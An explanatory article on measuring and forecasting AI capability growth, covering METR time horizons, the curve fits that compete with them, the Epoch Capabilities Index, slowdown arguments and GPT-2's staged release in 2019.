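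This matches the formula. Multiplying every task length by the same number multiplies every horizon by that number and leaves the slope unchanged. A shift by a factor of 2.3 changes the date a threshold is reached by 1.2 doublings, or about 160 days at the faster pace.

An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope. The January estimates rise from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is 6.5 doublings. If the guesses about long tasks made the Opus 4.5 horizon twice as long as it should be, the true number would be 5.5 doublings, and the doubling time between the two models would be 18% longer than it appeared.

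Kwa and colleagues found an example of such an error in another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from open-source software projects. Annotators estimated how long each problem would take a human. These tasks gave a doubling time of around 70 days, while METR's own tasks gave 143 days for models released in 2024. The annotators had underestimated the times for the easiest tasks most, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and the trend too steep. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, a related bias that the published data could not rule out.

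Task lengths also depend on who is timed. When METR tested models on a small set of problems from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours would take someone familiar with the code between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. METR recommends treating its task lengths as the time a new employee or freelancer would need.

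### Succeeding half the time

Few employers would be satisfied with someone who failed at half of their assignments. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which follows from the same fitted curve. Setting p to 0.8 in the formula gives

h₅₀/h₈₀ = 4^(1/β).

In the original data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long it would take a person. Under that model, the 80% horizon would be about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, so METR's curves fall more gradually than a constant failure rate implies.

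The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons was much larger for Opus 4.6. Before the March correction, its 80% horizon was 1 hour 3 minutes, about one-fourteenth of its 50% horizon. Quoting only the 50% horizon would mislead readers about what the model could do unattended.

METR replies that the choice of success rate hardly affects the trend. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. If the 50% horizon is five times as long as the 80% horizon and both double every 131 days, models reach 80% on tasks of a given length about ten months after they reach 50%. METR expects a similar trend at 99%, but measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Estimating the 99% horizon from the fitted curve is unreliable. With the same factor of five, the curve implies a 99% horizon about 200 times shorter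 than the 50% one, but small changes in the curve's slope, β, change that ratio greatly.

A model with a 50% success rate can still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. An attacker gains nothing from retrying a target on which the model always fails, but this may not matter to an attacker who can choose among many targets.

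The right success rate for a capability threshold therefore depends on the use. It may be well below 50% for attackers who can easily retry, but a company that wants an agent to run its systems for a week without supervision needs far more than 80%.

### The October 2026 reanalysis

METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that it barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes came from dropping that assumption. Their simpler model is

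ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t),

where α is the ability of the AI system and f is a smooth curve that can bend but never falls. METR's version is the special case in which f is a straight line. Another difference is that METR estimates a separate β for each AI system, while Nguyen and Fithian use one for all.

A second, more elaborate model also gives each task its own difficulty, so two tasks of the same length need not be equally hard. It also accounts for the similarity between repeated runs by one system on the same task. If those runs were independent, METR's type of model would predict that they would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual share was 83%. Six runs on the same task therefore provide much less information than single runs on six different tasks.

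To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. Both of their models did better on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy than a version of METR's method in which all systems share one β, and that version beat METR's original on 11. The success of a shared β is a reason to be cautious about the unusually wide gap between Opus 4.6's two horizons, because a shared β in METR's formula would give every system the same ratio between them.

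Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the generation around GPT-4. Some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The old and new curves almost coincide for the strongest and most recent systems, which are the ones that release decisions concern.

It may also help explain why the GPT-4 estimates moved so much in January. When a straight line is fitted to data with a bend, the result depends on how many tasks of each length the suite contains, and METR had just changed that mix.

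The reanalysis also supports METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities (α) from their second model to fit the chart, the abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than that model's own horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of general ability on this suite, even where the conversion into minutes is doubtful.

That reassurance does not extend to longer tasks because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond the present range. If there is another flat stretch between a day and a month, models could cross it very quickly, and a forecast like the one in the table above would be far too slow. A steep stretch would have the opposite effect.

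### Tasks with clear answers

Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks represent the ability people care about, which many critics dispute. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that the tasks cover only programming and AI research, and that the results do not show how many jobs AI could replace or how likely a takeover is. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. The time a task takes humans is also sometimes a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's results on video understanding, where task length had little connection with AI success.

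Even within programming, the tasks are tidier than ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation changes during the task or resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the headline result should have been that no model exceeded a 30% success rate on the messier half. Kwa and colleagues answer that performance improved at a similar rate on both halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. Both points are consistent with the data, which ended in early 2025, and they suggest that messiness lowers performance without slowing its improvement, at least within the limited range of messiness that an automatically scored task can have.

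*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. If maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, the true success rate could never exceed 50%, and METR's method would give no meaningful 50% horizon. In practice, the rejection rate probably varies with task length. The maintainers' standard may be irrelevant to dangerous uses, though, because untidy code can still break into a computer.

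The November suite addresses part of this criticism by including tasks that call for judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Its researchers nevertheless rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The suite has only a few such tasks, so Kinniment and colleagues had little basis for estimating a trend in judgement comparable to the one in coding.

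Company data also suggest a gap in everyday work. Faisal describes calculations by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, based on internal figures that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Naam put the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave values 33 and 41 times higher. METR found that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, which could explain much of the difference if the companies measured task length by the time their own engineers would need. The remaining factor of at least two would have to come from messier tasks, stricter standards for success or errors in the extrapolation.

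## Exponential, levelling off or speeding up: rival fits to the same data

METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of its time horizons, which assumes that growth is exponential. Other curves fit much the same data but lead to very different forecasts. In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania published *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which presents two curves that level off. Two months later, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of capability and concluded that progress had sped up on three of the measures.

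### An S-curve with a ceiling of three to four hours

Ge and colleagues used METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). Their simpler fit is a logistic curve, also called a sigmoid:

h(d) = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂)).

Here h is the 50% horizon in minutes, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and position. The best fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. The logistic fit in METR's original study had put it far in the future.

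A logistic curve inflects at half its ceiling, so the inflection date implies a ceiling. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, the record-setting models on either side of that date were OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, with 1 hour 50 minutes. Doubling those figures gives a ceiling of roughly 3 to 3.7 hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 was already above the refit's ceiling. METR had added it to its chart on 19 December 2025, and AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode from early January, gives its horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes. The refit is dated 9 February, but its list of models ends just before Opus 4.5. On 20 February METR added Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon is about 12 hours. Part of the gap between that figure and the ceiling comes from METR's new task suite, which lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling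 by the same proportion gives about five hours, which is less than half the estimate for Opus 4.6 and just below the bottom of its very wide confidence interval.

The S-curve reflected a real slowdown. In the METR data that Epoch AI reproduces, the best horizon rose from 22 minutes for o1-preview in September 2024 to 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025, a doubling every 106 days. GPT-5 reached 137 minutes that August, a doubling every 193 days. Growth had slowed only to its average pace since 2019, but the S-curve showed the slowdown as the approach to a ceiling.

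The way Ge and colleagues measured error made this more likely. They chose the curve that minimised the squared error in minutes, which gives the newest models nearly all the weight. In effect, a handful of models from a single year determined the shape of a curve meant to describe seven years. If a curve puts a model with a 5-minute horizon at 10 minutes, that adds 25 to the sum of squares, while missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by a tenth adds 188. On a logarithmic scale, which METR uses, the first error counts about fifty times as much as the second.

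The uncertainty in METR's horizons is roughly proportional to their length, so an error of 14 minutes matters much less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4. This favours measuring error on a logarithmic scale, though someone who cares about hours of work might still prefer to measure it in hours.

### Separate curves for base models and reasoning

The second fit in the paper has a mechanism behind it. Ge and colleagues treat a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

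h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d)).

The term b stands for the base model, which improves through more data, larger size and better curation. The term r stands for reasoning and is zero for models without it. If both are logistic curves, the base curve inflects on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. On this account, scaling drove the early exponential growth until it became too expensive, and reasoning then drove further growth just as the base models had little room left to improve.

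A theorem in the paper describes how such a product behaves. It takes k logistic curves of equal steepness, with inflection points evenly spaced at α, 2α and so on up to kα:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and α is at least 2.

Before time zero, f grows like eᵏˣ. Between the inflection points, it grows at a falling rate. After the last inflection point, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

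The proportional growth rate of σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), which is close to 1 well before the inflection, one half at the inflection, and close to 0 well after it. Growth rates add when curves are multiplied, so the product's growth rate is roughly the number of technologies that have not yet inflected. With two technologies, it falls from about 2 to about 1 after the first inflects, and to about 0 after the second.

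In this simplified version the growth rate can only fall, so the theorem does not explain the faster progress after 2024. The fitted formula can speed up because its "1 +" allows the reasoning term to start near zero and later become the larger term. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of technologies. If researchers keep adding new ones, the product need not level off, and Ge and colleagues say the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives.

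This second forecast was much harder to refute than the first. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and only then flattened, so the February results for Opus 4.6 hardly bear on it. In the formula, the reasoning curve reaches half its maximum in June 2026, so if the base curve is nearly flat by then, the horizon can at most double afterwards. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes and doubling every 196 days, the horizon would reach about seven hours in July 2026, which gives a rough upper limit of around 15 hours. METR's November results, which Faisal reports, put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. The new suite is not directly comparable with the old one, but it is hard to attribute so large a gap to the change of tasks.

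### What the reported errors can show

Ge and colleagues report the mean squared error of five curves. The last column below gives the square root of each error, which is easier to interpret as the typical size of a miss.

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two logistic curves multiplied | Success or failure on tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
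| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two flexible curves (splines) multiplied | Success or failure on tasks | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two exponentials multiplied | Success or failure on tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic curve has by far the lowest error, but it is also the only curve that the researchers fitted to the quantity in the error column. The product of two exponentials, in the last row, includes a plain exponential as a limiting case, reached by shrinking the reasoning term to zero. If both had been fitted to minimise the same error, the product could not have done worse than the plain exponential. Its error is more than eight times as large, so the table reflects differences in fitting procedure at least as much as differences in curve shape.

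All five errors are also in-sample, meaning they measure how well each curve reproduces the points used to fit it. Extra parameters nearly always reduce such errors, whether or not they improve forecasts. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems, call the comparison unfair, and describe continued exponential growth as plausible. They wanted to show that existing forecasts were fragile.

Their paper succeeds at that more modest aim. Its conclusion goes further and describes the growth as "plateauing or possibly linear". The version for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. METR objects to logistic fits partly because the ceiling is so hard to estimate from early data, the problem that Sandberg and colleagues described.

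### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's chart relies on one set of software tasks, so disputes about the chart are partly about those tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks, which lets Epoch AI compare models released years apart even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

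score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

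Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Its statistical model does not use release dates or training compute, so it does not assume the smooth trend over time that appears in the results. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and places every other AI model relative to those two. An AI model is included only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes carry little information.

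Each extra point on this index multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, so a straight line over time means those odds grow exponentially. At 15 points a year, the odds rise 3.3-fold annually on WeirdML and 23-fold on ARC-AGI.

The index has the same faults as the benchmarks it combines. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for well-known benchmarks, and that a specialised model may score low despite being excellent in its own field. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

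### When the index sped up

Epoch AI first looked for a change of pace in scores from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted the scores of the 17 record-setting models with two straight lines that meet at a bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, with scores growing by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Resampling the data gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one. Two lines also fitted better than one under both standard penalties for extra parameters, although 17 models are too few to establish much about the exact shape of the trend.

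Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, but the dates don't quite match. The 90% interval for the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The method may explain the mismatch, because the two fitted lines have to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump, the fit could only represent it as steeper growth that began earlier. Early scores are also imprecise. The interval for the first version of GPT-4 is 18 points wide, which is more than a year of progress at the later pace.

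### Eight curves and four measures

The April 2026 comparison removed that restriction and tested the curves on data they had not seen. Epoch AI used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. Its eight candidates were:

- a single straight line;
- two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest;
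- a line with at most one bend;
- five curves that bend upward, the steepest being a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date.

These fits use the logarithms of METR's horizons, so a straight line means exponential growth with a constant doubling time, and an exponential curve means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted every curve to the data up to a cut-off date, recorded how badly each one predicted later models, then added one more model and repeated the process. The main test was the error over the six months after the cut-off. This test is much closer to actual forecasting than the errors in the University of Pennsylvania paper. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and checked whether removing single observations changed the ranking.

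The pair of unconnected lines did best across the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index combined. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the upward-bending curves also did well on each individual measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate or whether growth was still speeding up.

The comparison shows that progress in early 2026 was faster than the old trend, which contradicts an inflection in mid-2025. It doesn't test for a ceiling further ahead, and it could not have found a gradual levelling-off, because none of the eight candidates is S-shaped and Epoch AI constrained the smooth ones to bend only upward.

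The best-fitting description also relies partly on hindsight. Nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models in mid-2024, because none existed yet. A forecaster using the best curve available then would have missed the change, and one using the same method today would miss the next.

### The measure that did not speed up

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on settings like WeirdML's, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. It also warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converted the same benchmark into task lengths and also found that one curve fits well from June 2023 to February 2026, but it relied on language models to estimate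 how long people would need for the tasks.

The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best because a program can check the answer. Newsroom America, citing coverage of METR's November results, reports that the method is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than the name "capabilities index" suggests. This offers little reassurance about hacking, since a program can usually check whether an attack worked.

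### Growth without a ceiling

Some people expect METR's curve to bend upward. The usual reason, which Todd gives in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that a model that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks may need little else to work for several months. A reader's comment below the article points out that people don't develop this way. A junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily lead a project for years.

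*Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, the post in which Cotra withdrew one of her forecasts, offers a different argument. Nobody can divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a project lasting months usually consists of pieces that a team can do in parallel. If so, an agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of almost any length by splitting them up. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

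METR counts work as a single long task only if it cannot be trivially split, so a thousand one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks. If almost all year-long projects can be divided into shorter tasks, there may be few year-long tasks by this definition, and a time horizon that rose towards infinity would show only that the test had run out of longer tasks.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reaches a similar prediction from the slope of METR's fitted curves. Newer models' success rates fall more gradually as tasks get longer, and extending that trend makes an infinite horizon at a finite date seem plausible. Across companies, the trend became statistically significant only when Opus 4.5 was added. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single shared slope predicts better than separate ones, which is another reason not to rely much on the trend.

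### Forecasts with a number and a date

Forecasts made in advance are a better test than any fit. The table below lists those that gave a date and either a horizon or a change in its growth. Horizons are for 50% success unless noted.

| Forecast | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fast scenario described by Greenblatt | 8 hours by about August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) |
| *AI 2027*, faster-than-exponential curve | 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025 | About 1 hour in February 2026 (Opus 4.6) |
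| Ge and colleagues, single logistic | Never above 3 to 3.7 hours | About 12 hours in February 2026 (Opus 4.6) |
| Ge and colleagues, two technologies | Levelling off after July 2026 | Still doubling every 3.6 months in November |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About a working week in November (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | About a working week in November (GPT-6 Astra) |

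Forecasting errors in 2025 were mostly overestimates. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonable arguments for an 8-hour horizon by that summer if developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning and got very large training runs to work. Both happened to some extent, but without a large jump. He estimated the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

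*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included a curve on which each doubling came sooner than the one before. A commenter on tdo's page noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes would have to grow roughly tenfold by December to stay on that curve. Another pointed out that the scenario required a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by the end of August 2025, when the best models scored about 75%.

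In 2026 the errors were underestimates instead. Cotra's forecast of 14 January started from Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she raised this to 24 because recent growth looked faster. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. METR then measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and on 5 March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. The results on individual tasks impressed her more than the overall time horizon. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Her new end-of-year guess was more than 100 hours.

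If a working week is 40 hours, the November result is at the upper edge of her first range and well below her second guess. Her original median was too low by a factor of 1.7. She retracted it in response to a single, very uncertain measurement, and the retraction has not been borne out so far, though newer models and the remaining weeks of the year could still change that.

A plain extrapolation would have been about as accurate as anyone's forecast. Starting from 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a year of growth gives 18 hours at the pace since 2019, 34 hours at the pace since 2023 and 84 hours at the pace since 2024. The 34-hour estimate came closest. This is a single comparison across two different task suites, so it is weak evidence for preferring the pace since 2023 in future forecasts.

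The *AI 2027* forecasters have also been surprised in both directions. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the probability of this below 4%. The estimate is derived from a METR study of Anthropic with a wide range of uncertainty, so this miss is less clear-cut than the ones in the table.

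### Converting one trend into another

Forecasters sometimes use the ECI to estimate horizons that METR has not measured. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used this method to reconstruct the frontier and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. That is 133 times the figure he derived from OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the figure for Google. He concludes that such charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research work.

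Part of that gap comes from the conversion rather than from METR's measurements. In METR's original data, the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon. Applying that ratio to Naam's reconstruction gives a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, while METR's results two months later were closer to 40. The rule of 5 index points per doubling was only approximate, and extending it through several more doublings multiplies any error. Naam's warning about practice is still fair, because even 40 hours on METR's tasks would be far above the company figures.

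### How fast forecast errors grow

Exponential trends are common in technology, and researchers have measured how well they extrapolate. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested this on historical cost data for 53 technologies. They pretended to stand at each past date, fitted a trend to the preceding years and compared its forecast with what happened next. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means a steady trend plus yearly shocks that are never undone. In the simplest version, with independent shocks, the variance of the forecast error is

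σ²(τ + τ²/m),

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second from having misjudged the trend. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks tend to persist from one year to the next, which makes the errors larger.

The formula can be used to roughly estimate the uncertainty in METR's trend. Greenblatt's doubling times correspond to 1.7 doublings a year over the long run, 2.0 in 2024 and 2.7 in 2025, so half a doubling is a reasonable guess for a typical shock. With seven years of data, a one-year forecast of the horizon would typically be off by a factor of about 1.4, and a three-year forecast by a factor of 2. With only two years of data, the three-year error rises to a factor of 2.6. Relying on the recent, faster trend therefore makes forecasts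 less precise, and is worthwhile only if the older data describe a process that has ended.

By this standard, Cotra's January forecast missed by a fairly ordinary amount. The single logistic curve was off by a factor of more than three within two weeks. But the formula assumes the underlying trend continues, so it doesn't measure the chance of hitting a ceiling.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay from the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposes a rule for estimating the chance that a trend will end soon when the process behind it is not understood. If the trend has lasted t years, the probability that it ends within the next s years is s/(t + s). If the AI trend is dated from 2019, it has lasted seven years, and the rule gives a 22% chance that it ends within two more. The essay lists the levelling-off forecast from Ge and colleagues first among premature forecasts, followed by official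 forecasts that solar power was about to stop accelerating and that falling birth rates were about to stabilise.

The rule's result depends on what counts as the trend. Reasoning models were about 20 months old when the essay appeared. If their faster pace counts as a separate trend, the same formula gives a 54% chance that it ends within two years. The essay's examples were also chosen because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often a forecast of levelling off is right.

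### The case for a slowdown

The best arguments for a slowdown are based on the inputs to progress and do not depend on fitting a curve. One concerns reinforcement learning. A developer can expand a method very quickly and at little cost while it uses only a tiny share of the developer's computing power, but not once that share becomes large.

Suppose that reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows tenfold each year, while the total budget triples. Its share rises to 3%, then 11%, then 37%. In the fourth year it would need more than the entire budget. From then on it can grow no faster than the budget, so its growth drops from tenfold to at most threefold a year, even though nothing has gone wrong with the method. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling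 the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million, which nobody could afford.

Better training data may be a similar one-off gain. Developers have reportedly spent billions of dollars on material written by specialists, such as the intermediate steps of a mathematical proof. Replacing casual internet text with this material improves a model a great deal, but a developer can do it only once. Letting models reason for longer also helps, but users pay for the extra reasoning on every task. If the longest tasks cost nearly as much to do with a model as with a person, a model could reach a long time horizon in tests well before many people could afford to use it for such tasks.

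These arguments fit some of the evidence above, since progress sped up where reinforcement learning works best but not visibly on WeirdML. On the same reasoning, some forecasters expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a substantial share of compute. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

Longer reasoning can't account for most of the gain, either. In METR's tests, GPT-4o levelled off at tasks of about 10 minutes however much text it was allowed to produce, while GPT-5 reached more than two hours, so spending more on GPT-4o would not have matched GPT-5's results. The cost of a given level of ability has also tended to fall quickly after a model first reaches it.

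Critics of the slowdown argument usually reply that new methods have so far arrived before the old ones stopped producing improvements. In 2024 many people thought that pretraining had stopped producing them, but Epoch AI's data show progress speeding up that year. Pretraining loss fell again in 2026. Automated AI research may become the next source of growth.

This answer describes a good track record but gives no reason why it must continue. The Astral Codex Ten essay gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets. Each generation reached its limit and was replaced by a better one, until the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody wanted to pay for the next step. An exponential fitted to the earlier records would have worked for decades, then failed for a reason unrelated to the shape of the curve.

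So the disagreement is about how long current methods can keep growing and what might replace them. Developers know what share of their training compute goes to reinforcement learning and how fast that share is rising. Publishing those two numbers would make the first question much easier to judge, and would help forecasters more than fitting another curve to METR's data.

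## GPT-2 in 2019: a language model released in stages

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for a page or more in mostly coherent English, though even on familiar topics only about half of its attempts were good. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, training code and training data, and released a version less than a tenth of the size.

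In its announcement, OpenAI did not commit to further releases, only to discussing its strategy publicly six months later. In May it adopted what it called "staged release", and by November it had published three larger versions.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | OpenAI's stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Lets researchers experiment while the larger versions stay private |
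| May | 355 million | 23% | Much less risky than the full model, and many groups could already train a similar one |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Many beneficial uses and little sign of misuse |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Hardly more convincing than the previous version, no strong evidence of misuse, and a complete test of staged release |

OpenAI first counted the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The table uses its later figures.

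### The part played by the compute trend

OpenAI was thinking partly about future models. Its *AI and compute* (2018) had reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. OpenAI thought this could continue for several more years, and concluded that work on safety and malicious use had to start before stronger models arrived.

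GPT-2 seemed to confirm that more computation brought more ability. It was essentially OpenAI's previous model, GPT, with over ten times the parameters and data. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, later wrote in *Import AI 375* (2024) that the staff looked at GPT-2 and saw all the successors they could build just by making it larger. They had already begun the research that led to the scaling laws of 2020.

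The compute used in the largest training runs was growing too fast for the trend to last long. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for these runs cost several million dollars, and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes 17.6 doublings, or five years at the 2018 pace of 11.5-fold growth a year if chips get no cheaper. In data from 2012 to mid-2021, compute doubled every 6.2 months, or grew about 3.8-fold a year.

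Either rate was a good reason to expect much stronger models. But the curve measured an input to training, so it could not show which model would first do serious harm. OpenAI also set no capability threshold. For the May release, it listed the factors it had considered, such as how easily people could get coherent text from each version, how soon others might publish a copy, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses, but it gave no number for any of them at which it would have stopped a release.

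OpenAI in effect gave two justifications for the staged release: GPT-2 was dangerous, and the release was practice for later models. These need different evidence. To support the first, OpenAI had to show what harm GPT-2 could do. GPT-2's own danger mattered much less for practice, and a fairly harmless model was a good choice because mistakes would do little harm. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It argued that AI researchers would eventually need norms for publishing risky work, as biotechnology and computer security already did.

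### Evidence gathered between releases

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and four partner institutions learned during the delay. The partners' contracts required them to report to OpenAI every four weeks and to publish only with its approval, which it could refuse on safety grounds.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain studied whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. At first they used only the most readable three or four of every 20 stories. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and stories from the two larger versions credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to real New York Times articles. These figures partly reflect the judgement of the person who chose the stories.

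A second study removed that human selection. Each of the three larger versions generated 300 stories from the first sentence of one article about a North Korean cargo ship. For each version, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10, on which the average was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away, and none of those who commented suspected that a machine had written the story.

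The difference between the two largest versions' average scores was not statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cites this as a reason to publish the full model. But a developer that compares each version only with the one before can justify every release in a long series, even if the first and last versions are far apart. The average may also be the wrong measure, since a propagandist can throw away the bad stories. Of the 200 readers who rated each version, 19 gave the full model perfect marks and 14 gave them to the 774-million-parameter version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

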